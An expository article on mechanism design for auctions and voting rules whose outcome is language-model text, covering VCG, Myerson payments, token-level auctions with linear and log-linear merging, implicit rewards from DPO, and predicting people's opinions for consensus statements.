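# Auctions and voting rules whose outcome is a text written by a language model

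## Auctions, voting rules and language models: the background

Auctions and elections both turn the reports of several people who want different things into a single decision. Economists call such a rule a mechanism, and mechanism design is the study of which rules work well when participants act in their own interests. For most of its history, the field has dealt with outcomes that someone could list in advance, such as which bidder gets the painting or which candidate takes office.

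Since about 2023, researchers have also designed mechanisms whose outcome is a text written by a language model. In some, advertisers pay for influence over a chatbot's reply. In others, a model reads many people's opinions and drafts one statement for the whole group. In work on generative social choice, the model instead drafts a few statements that together represent a population. Classical mechanisms come with two kinds of guarantee: that honesty is each participant's best strategy, and that the outcome is good or fair for the group. Whether either guarantee holds when the outcome is a text depends on what the classical proofs assume.

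### Honesty, participation and welfare

Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* lays out the standard set-up, which has a set of possible outcomes and a group of participants. Each participant has a private value, measured in money, for every outcome. It wants to maximise its utility, which is its value for the chosen outcome minus whatever it pays. The social welfare of an outcome is the sum of all participants' values for it. Some designs for text add a term for the user, who reads the reply but doesn't bid.

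The designer wants to pick the outcome with the highest social welfare but sees only what participants report. If participants understate or inflate their values, the designer maximises the sum of the reported values instead of the true ones. Designers are therefore interested in strategyproof mechanisms, in which honest reporting is each participant's best strategy whatever the others report, so no one has a reason to guess what their rivals will do. These mechanisms are also called "truthful" or "dominant-strategy incentive compatible".

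A mechanism is individually rational if taking part never leaves a participant worse off. Formally, Nisan requires that an honest participant's utility never fall below zero, the utility of not taking part.

### Payments that make honesty pay

Suppose one item is for sale and three bidders value it at 10, 7 and 4. If the seller gives it free to whoever reports the highest value, everyone exaggerates. If the winner pays its own bid, the bidder with value 10 gains nothing by bidding 10. It should bid just above 7, but it doesn't know the other bidders' values. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), Vickrey suggested what is now called the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, which is 7 in this example.

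The second-price auction is strategyproof because the winner pays the highest rival bid, so a bidder's own bid affects only whether they win. Bidding above or below one's true value changes the result only when the highest rival bid falls between the bid and the true value. An overbidder then wins at a loss, and an underbidder misses a profitable purchase.

Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, extended the idea to outcomes that come in degrees. In that paper the degree is a bidder's probability of getting the object, but the same mathematics covers a share of a page or of a reader's attention. The key assumption is that one number, the value per unit, describes everything the auctioneer needs to know about a bidder. Write x(b) for the amount a bidder receives when it bids b and the other bids stay fixed. Honesty is then optimal if and only if two conditions hold. The rule must be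 monotone, so that x(b) never falls as b rises. And, if a bidder at zero gets nothing and pays nothing, the payment must be

p(b) = b · x(b) − ∫₀ᵇ x(z) dz.

Suppose a rule gives an advertiser no space for a bid below 2, 30% of the space for a bid from 2 up to 5, and 80% for a bid of 5 or more. An advertiser with value 6 who bids 6 gets 80%, worth 4.8 to it. The integral of its share over bids from 0 to 6 is 0.3 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.7, so it pays 4.8 − 1.7 = 3.1 and keeps 1.7. Equivalently, the first 30% costs 2 per unit and the next 50% costs 5 per unit, because those are the lowest bids that would have won them. If the advertiser had bid 4, it would have paid 0.6 for space worth 1.8 and kept 1.2.

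If a rule is not monotone, no payments can make truthful bidding optimal for every advertiser. For example, a rule might give 80% of the space to a bid of 4 and only 30% to a bid of 6. The extra half of the space is worth 2 to an advertiser with value 4 and 3 to one with value 6. It must cost at most 2 to keep the low-value advertiser from bidding 6, and at least 3 to keep the high-value advertiser from bidding 4, which is impossible. Much of the work on auctions for text is therefore about finding a monotone rule, since the payments then follow from the formula.

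Myerson proved his payment characterization for auctions in which reporting truthfully is best on average if the other bidders are truthful too. Most designers want a stronger property, strategyproofness, which means that reporting truthfully is best whatever the other bidders do. Lecture notes such as Brown University's *Myerson's Payment Characterization* (2025) give a proof for that case.

### When one number is not enough

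A single number may not capture everything an advertiser cares about in a reply. The standard tool for that case is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. Every participant reports a value for every outcome, the auctioneer picks the outcome with the highest total reported value, and each participant pays an amount equal to the loss its presence causes the others.

Say a chatbot could give one of three replies, A, B and C, and two advertisers value them as follows.

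| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Advertiser 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Reply C wins with a total of 4. Without advertiser 1, the best reply for advertiser 2 would have been worth 2 to it, the same as C. Advertiser 2 therefore loses nothing because of advertiser 1, and advertiser 1 pays 0. Without advertiser 2, advertiser 1 would have got reply A, worth 3 to it, instead of C, which is worth 2. Advertiser 2 pays 1 for that loss.

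Neither advertiser can do better by lying. Advertiser 1 prefers A and could get it by reporting a value of 5 for A. But advertiser 2's value would then fall from 2 to 0, so advertiser 1 would have to pay 2 for a reply worth 3, leaving it with 1 instead of its current 2. If advertiser 2 reported that C is worth only 1.5, hoping to pay less, C would still win and the payment would still be 1, because it depends only on advertiser 1's numbers. In general, each participant's utility after payment equals the total welfare of the chosen outcome minus an amount it can't affect. Each participant therefore benefits most when total welfare is highest, and does best by reporting the truth and letting the auctioneer maximise welfare. The second-price auction is the special case with a single item.

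Brown University's *The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism* (2025) lists several weaknesses that VCG has even in ordinary auctions: an extra bidder can lower the revenue, valuable goods can sell for nothing, and bidders can gain by colluding or by one bidder posing as several. The example above shows how easy collusion is. If advertiser 1 reports that C is worth 3 rather than 2, C still wins and advertiser 1 still pays 0, but advertiser 2's payment drops from 1 to 0. Strategyproofness only protects against a bidder who lies alone. Nisan's proof of individual rationality also assumes that nobody puts a negative value on any outcome. That is reasonable in an auction of paintings, but less so when a reply could recommend an advertiser's competitor.

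Designers have very little room beyond VCG if participants may hold any values over three or more outcomes. Nisan reports a theorem by Kevin Roberts that every strategyproof mechanism is then a weighted form of VCG. The auctioneer may count some participants more heavily, give some outcomes a fixed bonus and exclude other outcomes in advance, but must then pick the outcome with the highest score. Designers who want something else have to restrict what participants can report, usually to one number per bidder, as in Myerson's setting.

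### Voting without money

When a group drafts a common statement, nobody pays, so the group can't rely on the payments that made honesty optimal. Suppose seven people vote on drafts A, B and C, the draft with the most first-place votes wins, and C wins any tie. Three people put B first and three put C first. The seventh prefers A to B and B to C. An honest vote for A leaves B and C tied, so C wins. The seventh person therefore does better by voting falsely for B, which then wins.

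A better way of counting votes won't remove the problem. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved what is now called the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. It applies to voting rules that let voters rank the options in any order, always choose a single winner without using chance, and allow at least three different options to win. Such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that the same voter's favourite always wins.

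Each condition matters. With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof. If the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their own favourite point, then choosing the median favourite is strategyproof too. Chance helps somewhat, since drawing a voter at random and adopting that voter's favourite gives nobody a reason to lie. But Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that strategyproof rules with chance are all lotteries over simple rules, in each of which either only one voter can affect the outcome or only two outcomes are possible. So although language models pick their words partly at random, this randomness does not remove the limits on strategyproof rules in general.

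Fairness is separate from honesty. A slate is a small set of statements chosen together, and one common idea of fairness for slates is proportional representation, where a group's share of the slate should match its share of the population. If 40% of people hold a view, about two of five statements should express it.

The core is a stricter test of whether any group has reason to reject a slate. For a slate of five statements, a fifth of the population may propose one alternative statement, two-fifths may propose two, and so on. The slate is in the core if no group can make a proposal that all its members would prefer to the whole slate.

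### How a language model produces text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023), which proposed the first token-by-token auction, treats the model as a function that takes the text so far and returns a probability for every token that might come next. In an example from *Mechanism design for large language models* (Duetting and Zuo, 2025), the text so far is "Mechanism Design for", and the model gives "Large" a probability of 0.8 and "Generative" 0.2. The computer draws one of them at random with those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end.

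A language model also defines a probability distribution over complete texts, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. An auction for text can therefore alter either the probabilities of the next token or the probabilities of complete replies.

Because the reply is drawn at random, an advertiser can't know which one will come out, so "strategyproof" usually means only that honesty maximises the advertiser's average utility over the draws. Nisan contrasts this with a stronger guarantee, under which honesty would be best even for a participant who knew how the draws would fall. The weaker guarantee suits an advertiser who buys thousands of replies a day and cares about the average, but it is less suitable for a participant who dislikes risk.

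Auctions for replies usually start from a reference model, the language model that would answer the user if nobody were bidding. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, measure how useful a reply is to the user by its closeness to the reference model. They represent how much an advertiser values a given text by a number called a reward. They score a way of answering by the advertisers' expected rewards minus a penalty for departing from the reference model. A larger penalty weight favours the user over the advertisers.

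The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the new distribution p from the reference distribution q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) ),

with the sum running over every text y. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as p puts weight on texts that q makes unlikely. With q at 0.8 for "Large" and 0.2 for "Generative", moving to an even split gives a divergence of about 0.22 (in natural logarithms), and choosing "Generative" every time gives about 1.61. If p allows a text that q rules out completely, the divergence is infinite.

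The divergence is a convenient measure but only a rough stand-in for the user's interests. Suppose the reference model would make a certain false claim once in a million replies, and after the auction the model makes it once in a hundred, while the relative probabilities of all other replies stay the same. The divergence is about 0.08, well below that of the harmless even split between "Large" and "Generative".

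### What changes when the outcome is a text

VCG requires finding the best possible text, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of a hundred tokens. Soumalias and colleagues point out that this search is intractable, and that VCG is no longer guaranteed to be strategyproof if the auctioneer settles for a good reply instead of the best one. A participant may then gain by making a false report that steers the search toward a reply it prefers. Auctions for bundles of goods had the same problem long before language models. One remedy is to draw a short list of candidate replies without looking at the bids, then run VCG on the list. Honesty remains optimal because the weighted form of VCG allows the auctioneer to exclude outcomes in advance. However, the welfare guarantee is then only that the winner is the best reply on the list, and the list may contain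 only poor replies.

Participants cannot state a value for each text. *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (Feizi, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how a computer's processor and memory work together and gets a reply that ends by praising a particular laptop. The mention's value to the laptop's maker depends on its wording, but the maker may have to bid before the model has written it. Participants don't solve this problem by submitting their own language models. Such a model shows what its owner would like to publish, but, as Dütting and colleagues stress, it assigns no values, and it doesn't establish how its owner would rank two texts that both fall short. A mechanism for text therefore has to use a substitute for the participants' values, and a proof that honesty is optimal holds only as far as the substitute is accurate.

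Finally, the outcome depends on a language model that nobody fully controls. A seller who auctions a painting hands over the painting itself, but an auctioneer who awards an advertiser 80% of the space in a reply can only instruct a model to write the reply that way. The model may follow the instruction loosely or praise the advertiser in words that put readers off. A higher bid can therefore sometimes lead to a worse text, even when the space awarded meets Myerson's conditions perfectly. In ordinary search advertising, the platform can learn how often people click on an advertisement because the same one appears repeatedly, but Feizi and colleagues note that a language model words it differently for every query. Voting has a similar problem, since a model that drafts a group's statement can lean towards some opinions because of its training rather than anyone's vote. The theorems about voting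 rules don't cover that case, because they assume that the votes alone determine the outcome or its odds.

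## Measuring how much a participant values a text

A mechanism for text needs a number for how much each participant values a reply, or at least a ranking of the replies, even though nobody has seen those replies before. Designers have four main ways to get this information.

| The participant supplies | The mechanism computes | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| A value per click | That value times a predicted click-through rate | Money |
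| A reward function | The function's score for the text | Money, if the participant writes it that way |
| Its own language model | The log of that model's probability for the text divided by the reference model's | None |
| A written opinion | A prediction of how far the person would agree | Points on a rating scale |

An auction can use clicks, reward functions or language models to measure how much a participant values a text. When a group drafts a statement, written opinions are the natural input, since few people could supply anything else.

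### A value per click

A reply with a 2% click-through rate is worth 12 cents to an advertiser that earns $6 per click. The advertiser reports only the $6, so Myerson's payments apply. The platform predicts how each wording affects the click-through rate.

If advertisers pay only when someone clicks, some errors in the predicted click rates give no one a reason to lie. If the platform overestimates every rate by the same factor, an advertiser's earnings and payments both fall short by that factor, so its best bid stays the same. But an advertiser can gain by lying when the error differs between wordings. Suppose a bid from $2 up to $5 buys a brief mention with a predicted rate of 2%, and a higher bid buys a glowing recommendation with a predicted rate of 4%. Myerson's formula then sets prices of $2 and $3.50 per click. By the platform's predictions, an advertiser that values a click at $6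 makes 8 cents from the mention and 10 cents from the recommendation. But if readers distrust the recommendation and click on it only 2% of the time, the advertiser makes 5 cents from it, and does better by bidding $4 than by bidding its true value.

Clicks also don't measure everything advertisers care about. If nobody clicks, a reply that disparages a brand counts the same as one that never mentions it.

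### A reward function

Soumalias and colleagues let an advertiser submit a whole reward function, which assigns a number to any reply. A music school might assign 10 cents to a reply that names it, 30 cents to one that recommends it and minus 20 cents to one that recommends a rival. Their auction, MOSAIC, uses the function only to score the candidate replies it has sampled, so in principle the school could score those replies on request without revealing the rest of its function.

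Simple rules like these ignore most differences in wording. A firm can instead train a reward model on its staff's choices between pairs of replies to the same prompt. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that staff prefer reply y₁ to reply y₂ with probability

exp(r(y₁)) / ( exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂)) ),

where r is the reward. A gap of 1 between two rewards means that staff pick the better reply about 73% of the time. The gap measures how consistently they choose, which may have little to do with money. If everyone agrees that one slogan is very slightly better, the gap will be large even though the firm would pay almost nothing for the improvement. A firm that wants to bid with such a model has to work out separately what a unit of reward is worth to it.

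### The participant's own language model

Some advertisers may have a language model that suits their purposes but no reward function. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to work backwards from the model to a reward, provided that its owner trained it in the standard way. For a given prompt, this training looks for the distribution p that maximises

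Σ p(y) · r(y) − β · KL(p‖q),

where q is the reference model and β sets the weight of the penalty for departing from it. To find the best p, define a new distribution

p\*(y) = q(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of q(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all texts, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logs and rearranging gives

r(y) = β · log( p\*(y) / q(y) ) + β · log Z.

Substituting this into the training objective gives β · log Z − β · KL(p‖p\*). The first term doesn't depend on p, and the divergence is zero only when p equals p\*, so p\* maximizes the objective. If training has succeeded, the advertiser's model is p\*, and anyone who can look up the two models' probabilities can calculate the log ratio.

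Suppose there are only two possible replies, one that names the advertiser and one that doesn't. The reference model names it 10% of the time, and the advertiser's own model does so 50% of the time. The log ratios are log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 for the reply with the name and log(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 for the reply without it. If β is 1, the advertiser values being named 2.20 units more than not being named.

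The term β · log Z, which is the same for every reply to a given prompt, can't be recovered from the models. Rewards of 11.61 and 9.41 would have produced the same model as 1.61 and −0.59. The missing constant doesn't affect which reply wins, because it adds the same amount to every candidate, and it doesn't affect MOSAIC's payments or anyone's incentive to be honest. It does affect individual rationality if that means a utility of at least zero, because the zero point is unknown. Soumalias and colleagues set the constant to zero, which makes an advertiser's reward negative for any reply that is less likely under its model than under the reference model. They show that no strategyproof mechanism can then guarantee every advertiser a utility of at least zero while approximating the best distribution over a fixed set of candidates. The constant cancels, however, if one compares an advertiser's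 utility from taking part with its utility from staying out.

The constant also matters when a procedure compares people. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) look for a statement that gives the least satisfied person the highest possible score. If each person's scores can shift by an unknown constant, the choice of constants can determine who counts as least satisfied.

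The lack of a monetary unit is a more serious problem for auctions. Doubling both the rewards and β leaves the trained model unchanged, so a company that would pay a large sum for a mention and one that would pay a few cents can have identical models. Soumalias and colleagues set β to 1 for every advertiser in their experiments. Suppose an auctioneer also set β to 1 and counted one unit of reward as a dollar, and the advertiser in the example were the only bidder. With many candidate replies and a penalty weight of 1 in the auction itself, submitting its true model would raise its chance of being named from 10% to 50%, and MOSAIC would charge it about 51 cents. If being named is worth 20 cents to the advertiser, that increase is worth only 8 cents, so it would do better to submit a false model that names it in about 12% of replies.

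MOSAIC's proof of strategyproofness holds for rewards measured in money, but an advertiser that submits an honest language model hasn't yet reported those rewards. The sum of the rewards computed from the models isn't social welfare either. An auctioneer could also ask each advertiser to report its own β (about 0.09 dollars in this example), which would then work much like an ordinary bid.

The derivation also assumes that the advertiser trained its model on its true rewards. Soumalias and colleagues made the advertisers' models for their experiments by adding advertising instructions to the reference model's prompt. The log ratio can still be computed for such a model, but there is no basis for treating it as a measure of what an advertiser would pay. Dütting and colleagues assume less about advertisers' preferences in their token-by-token auction, requiring only a partial order over token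 distributions, but they assume that advertisers cannot misreport their models.

Even a model trained on its owner's true preferences can misjudge a new wording. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared log-ratio rewards with explicit reward models, which add an output layer to a language model to produce a score directly. They trained four small language models both ways to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed. Both kinds of reward ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases of these replies, the explicit reward models still made no mistakes, but the log ratios ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly, far worse than guessing. Training had raised the probability of particular words, which can lower the probability of other words with the same meaning. An advertiser whose model learned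 to favour "Try this laptop" might therefore appear to dislike "This laptop is worth trying".

That experiment used only a handful of hand-written replies. In broader tests on ordinary chat, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, log ratios again did worse than explicit reward models on paraphrases and translations, but at least as well when the subject changed to mathematics or code. Larger models may be less sensitive to wording, but for now an advertiser with enough data to train either kind has good reason to submit an explicit reward model.

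A model can judge well without writing well. In another test by Razin and colleagues, a language model's log ratios identified valid round trips through a network 99% of the time, although the same model never produced a valid one.

### Length bias

Blair and Larson leave out the reference model and score a statement by the log of its probability under a model that represents the person. Because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, every additional token lowers the score or leaves it unchanged. Suppose a vague statement has 10 tokens with a probability of 0.3 each, and a detailed statement that fits the person's views much better has 30 tokens with a probability of 0.6 each. The vague statement scores higher because it is shorter, with 10 · log 0.3 = −12.0 compared to 30 · log 0.6 = −15.3 for the detailed one.

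Dividing by the number of tokens reverses the result, with averages of −1.20 for the vague statement and −0.51 for the detailed one. But padding can raise the average. Adding 20 filler tokens with a probability of 0.95 each to the vague statement raises its average to −0.44, so it again scores higher than the detailed one. Dividing by the reference model's probability helps with both problems, because that probability also falls with length and filler is usually likely under both models. Length still has some effect, because many small differences can add up to a large ratio in a long text.

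### A written opinion

Blair and Larson tested whether these probabilities track what people think. They used data from 42 people who had each written their opinion on abortion and rated five statements about it from 1 to 5. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, each person's opinion and measured the probability it assigned to each statement as a paraphrase of that opinion, averaged over tokens. They calculated the rank correlation between these five scores and the person's five ratings. They repeated the test with only the last quarter, half or three-quarters of each opinion.

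The correlation rose as the model received more of the opinion. Blair and Larson plot the correlations but don't give the numbers, and describe them as "still somewhat low" even with the full text. Each person's rank correlation is based on only five statements, so it would typically be about 0.5 away from zero even if the scores were unrelated to the ratings. For this reason, only the average over all 42 people is very informative.

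The weakness may arise partly because the probability of a paraphrase reflects whether a person would have said something, rather than whether they would agree with it. Someone who wrote only about bodily autonomy might fully support a statement about access to contraception, yet the model would assign it a low probability as a paraphrase. Still, the probabilities do respond to the relevant words. When Blair and Larson told the model that a user favoured stricter gun laws and changed "less strict" to "more strict" in a sentence about background checks, the effect of the user's profile shifted far more at the changed word than at a typical word in the sentence.

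A designer can also ask a model directly how much someone would agree with a text. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) had an AI system interview people for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on three areas of employment policy. GPT-4.1 then read each transcript and predicted the person's support for new proposals in the same areas on a scale from 0 to 100, so it had directly relevant answers to work from. Choosing between drafts of a statement would still require precise predictions, since an error of 20 points could easily change which of two similar drafts a person seems to prefer.

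Models can do little better than guess when they have less information about a participant. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) tested predictions from people's demographic details, their other beliefs, or both. On political questions, the combined vote of several models was right 58.8% of the time with both kinds of information and 51.3% with neither. Accuracy was highest on religion, at 66.0%. Yet *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) cites earlier work in which models accurately predicted a person's votes on unseen policy statements from their previous votes. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but they suggest that a model needs information about a person's views on the issue at hand, for which a general profile is a poor substitute.

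Even a long and relevant text can mislead, because people write about whatever stands out to them. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) describes a baseball fan who rates a day at the ballpark 10 out of 10, while a model predicts a 5 from the fan's comments. Some fans who loved their day wrote mainly about what had gone wrong. A supporter of a policy may likewise spend a paragraph on its one flaw. Asking people for an overall verdict as well as reasons would catch many such cases, and so would letting them correct the prediction, as Fulay and colleagues do.

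Errors in the same direction are harder to deal with than random ones. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* also cites findings that models can predict majority groups better than minorities and can caricature the groups they imitate, although detailed personal information reduces the bias. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports that in 1,980 simulated discussions among groups of five AI agents, the groups started with only about a third of the diversity of views found in human citizens' assemblies. This is only indirect evidence, because the study tested simulated participants rather than predictions about real people. But if predicted opinions are also too similar, a statement will seem to have broader support than it does.

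*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) proves a fairness guarantee for slates of statements that allows for inaccurate predictions. The guarantee weakens gradually as the largest prediction error grows.

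## Selling influence word by word

A language model chooses one token at a time, so an auctioneer can let advertisers influence each choice. Dütting and colleagues designed their token auction for advertising space on a website, such as part of a page or of a chatbot's window. A language model can combine several advertisers' messages in that space, although it would be simpler to let the highest bidder write whatever it likes. An airline and a hotel in Hawaii, for example, might both be happy with one advertisement for a flight and a stay.

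### How the token auction works

Each advertiser supplies a language model that writes the kind of text it would like to publish, and a bid, which is a single number. The auctioneer then repeats four steps until the text is complete:

1. Run every advertiser's model on the text so far, to get each advertiser's preferred distribution over the next token.
2. Merge these distributions into one, with more weight on those of higher bidders.
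3. Draw a token from the merged distribution and add it to the text.
4. Charge each advertiser an amount that depends on the bids, the distributions and the token.

In the "Mechanism Design for" example from Dütting and colleagues, three participants bid 1, 2 and 2. The first participant's model gives "Large" a probability of 0.8, the second's always continues with "Large", and the third's always continues with "Generative". An average weighted by the bids gives "Large" a probability of (0.8 + 2 + 0)/5 = 0.56.

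The theory assumes that advertisers submit their true models and may be strategic only about their bids. Dütting and colleagues chose this set-up because they think it unrealistic to ask an advertiser for its value for every possible distribution over tokens. That would be harder than producing one preferred distribution, which is what language models learn to do.

### Ranking distributions without values

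An auctioneer who knows an advertiser's preferred distribution doesn't know how the advertiser would rank the alternatives. Suppose the advertiser's model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The advertiser would presumably prefer (0.7, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.2), which is further off in the same direction. It's unclear whether it would prefer (0.5, 0.5) or (0.8, 0.2), because the even split is closer but (0.8, 0.2) gives more probability to the token that is more likely under the advertiser's model.

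Dütting and colleagues therefore assume only a partial order, which ranks some pairs of distributions and leaves others unranked. An advertiser prefers one distribution to another if, for every token, the first distribution's probability is at least as close to the one it wants and errs in the same direction, if it errs at all. They then ask for two properties:

- **Payment monotonicity.** With the other bids fixed, an advertiser pays more for one bid than for another exactly when it also gets a better distribution. Otherwise it could change its bid to get a better distribution for less money.
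- **Consistent aggregation.** If one bid gets an advertiser a better distribution than another bid does against some set of rival bids, it never gets a worse one against any other set.

They prove that every mechanism with both properties is equivalent to one with monotone merging, in which a higher bid never gives an advertiser a worse distribution. Payments are numbers and can always be ranked, so if they have to follow preferences, the advertiser must also be able to rank all the distributions its own bids can produce. Consistency stops that ranking from reversing when rivals change their bids. The auctioneer can then relabel the bids so that higher ones give better distributions, without changing anyone's options. A designer who wants both properties can therefore consider only monotone merging rules.

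Payment monotonicity is a much weaker guarantee than strategyproofness. If the auctioneer takes a weighted average of the models' distributions and charges every advertiser its full bid, payments rise with the quality of the resulting distribution whenever the models disagree. Advertisers still have good reason to bid less than the influence is worth to them, as in any auction where winners pay what they bid. Strategyproofness requires a particular payment rule and a stronger assumption about what advertisers value.

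### Linear and log-linear merging

The weighted average in the example is called linear merging. If advertiser i bids bᵢ, its model gives token t the probability pᵢ(t), and B is the sum of the bids, the merged probability is

q(t) = Σ bᵢ · pᵢ(t) / B.

Log-linear merging averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which amounts to multiplying powers of them:

q(t) = (1/C) · Π pᵢ(t)^(bᵢ/B),

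where C makes the probabilities add up to 1. Both rules minimise a sum of KL divergences weighted by the bids. Linear merging minimises the divergences of the advertisers' distributions from the merged one, KL(pᵢ‖q), and log-linear merging minimises KL(q‖pᵢ). Dütting and colleagues relate the two rules to two stages of training. Linear merging gives what a model would learn from the advertisers' pooled training texts, weighted by their bids. Log-linear merging gives what it would learn from the weighted average of their rewards.

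If an advertiser places a positive bid and its model gives a word zero probability, log-linear merging excludes that word however much the others bid, whereas linear merging can still select it.

Only linear merging is monotone under the partial order. Under linear merging, as an advertiser raises its bid, the probability of every token moves towards the probability that advertiser wants and never overshoots it. Log-linear merging can overshoot, for example when there are three tokens, advertiser 1 wants the probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and advertiser 2 wants (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and bids 1.

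| Advertiser 1's bid | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.556 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Very large | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 |

Both advertisers want token 1 to have probability 1/2, and it does when advertiser 1 bids 0. When advertiser 1 bids 1, the probabilities of tokens 2 and 3 move closer to what it wants, but the probability of token 1 moves away from 1/2. The partial order doesn't rank these two outcomes, so no payment rule can satisfy payment monotonicity here.

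This failure depends on how advertisers judge distributions. If each advertiser wants KL(q‖pᵢ) to be as small as possible, log-linear merging is monotone too, because a rule that minimises a weighted sum can't increase one term when its weight goes up. A designer who knows that advertisers judge distributions this way can use log-linear merging, but linear merging works under weaker assumptions. Sampling from it also takes little compute, because the auctioneer can pick an advertiser with probability proportional to its bid and draw the token from only that advertiser's model. But calculating the payments still requires running all the models.

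### Paying the critical bid

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. A token auction has no single winner, but Dütting and colleagues find an equivalent by fixing the random number that the computer uses to draw the token, a method they call stable sampling. For each value of the random number, the advertiser gets one token if it bids below some threshold and another if it bids at or above the threshold. With a bid of zero, the first token would be drawn more often than the advertiser would like, and the second less often. An advertiser whose bid reaches the threshold pays the threshold, and otherwise it pays nothing.

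Suppose there are two tokens, A and B. Advertiser 1 wants them to have probabilities (0.8, 0.2), advertiser 2 wants (0.3, 0.7), and both bid 1, so linear merging gives (0.55, 0.45). The computer draws a number r between 0 and 1 and chooses A if r is at most A's merged probability, 0.55, and B otherwise.

- If r is below 0.3, the token would be A even if advertiser 1 bid nothing, so it pays nothing.
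- If r is between 0.3 and 0.55, the token is A only because of advertiser 1's bid. It pays the lowest bid that would have been enough, which is 0.5/(0.8 − r) − 1. That comes to 0.25 when r is 0.4 and 0.67 when r is 0.5.
- If r is above 0.55, the token is B and advertiser 1 pays nothing.

Averaged over all values of r, advertiser 1 pays about 0.097. In general the average payment is

zᵢ(bᵢ) = ½ ∫₀^bᵢ [ ‖q(b′) − pᵢ‖ − ‖q(bᵢ) − pᵢ‖ ] db′,

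where q(b′) is the merged distribution when advertiser i bids b′ and the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences over all tokens. This is Myerson's formula with closeness to the preferred distribution in place of the amount of space. The published proposition has the two distances the other way round, which would make every payment zero or negative. The proof leads to the version above, and Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, also writes the formula with the sign that keeps payments from being negative.

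With these payments, an honest bid is optimal if the advertiser's value for a distribution falls in proportion to that distribution's distance from the one it prefers. The honest bid is then the advertiser's value for moving one unit of probability toward its preferred distribution. In the example, advertiser 1's bid moves 0.25 of probability from B to A. If it values each unit at 1, it pays 0.097 for a shift worth 0.25. Its net gain is 0.153, and no other bid would give it more.

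Linear merging does not maximise social welfare under the same assumption. If advertiser 1 bid 2 in the example and advertiser 2 bid 1, advertiser 1 would gain twice as much from every shift towards A as advertiser 2 would lose. Their combined welfare would be highest under advertiser 1's own distribution, which gives A a probability of 0.8, but linear merging would give it only 0.63. The auctioneer may still want a compromise, for instance because it produces joint advertisements, but the payment rule can't make it efficient.

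Under monotone merging, stable sampling always exists for one advertiser, but Dütting and colleagues give monotone rules for which no single way of drawing tokens is stable for every advertiser when there are several. In one of them, the output is token 1 or token 2 with equal probability if nobody bids. Token 3 replaces token 1 if only the first advertiser bids, and token 2 if only the second does. If both bid, the output is token 3 or token 4 with equal probability. For a random number that gives token 1 when nobody bids, stability requires the token to change to 3 and stay there if the first advertiser bids and then the second joins. If they join in the opposite order, the token has to stay at 1 and then change to 4. These requirements conflict because the final bids are the same in both cases, so the token must be the same too.

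The average payments don't depend on how the auctioneer draws the tokens, so it can draw each token once, by any method, and charge each advertiser the average threshold for that token. In the example with A and B, advertiser 1 would pay 0.176 whenever A came up. However, the auctioneer can't always tell every advertiser which token this draw would have given if that advertiser hadn't bid.

### Submitting a false model

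The payments protect the auction against false bids but not against false models. Suppose advertiser 1 still wants (0.8, 0.2) but submits a model that always chooses A. If it also lowers its bid to 0.556, the merged distribution stays at (0.55, 0.45), but its average payment falls from 0.097 to 0.059. The exaggerated model shifts the output further per unit of bid, so the thresholds fall, for example from 0.67 to 0.4 when r is 0.5.

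It can do better still by keeping its bid at 1. The output is then (0.65, 0.35), even closer to what it wants, and it pays 0.135. If its value per unit is 1, it keeps 0.215 instead of 0.153. Advertiser 2 has the same incentive to submit a model that always chooses B. If both exaggerate and bid 1, the output is an even split and each pays 0.193, twice the honest amount. Both are worse off than if they had been honest, but neither can gain by going back to its true model.

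Soumalias and colleagues object that the token auction is easy to manipulate once advertisers can misreport their models. Dütting and colleagues answer that useful misreporting is implausible, or at least impractical. They argue that it is unclear how a language model arrives at its probabilities, so an advertiser could hardly know which changes at a given token would lead to a better text. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues repeated this reply in 2025 in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models (Extended Abstract)*.

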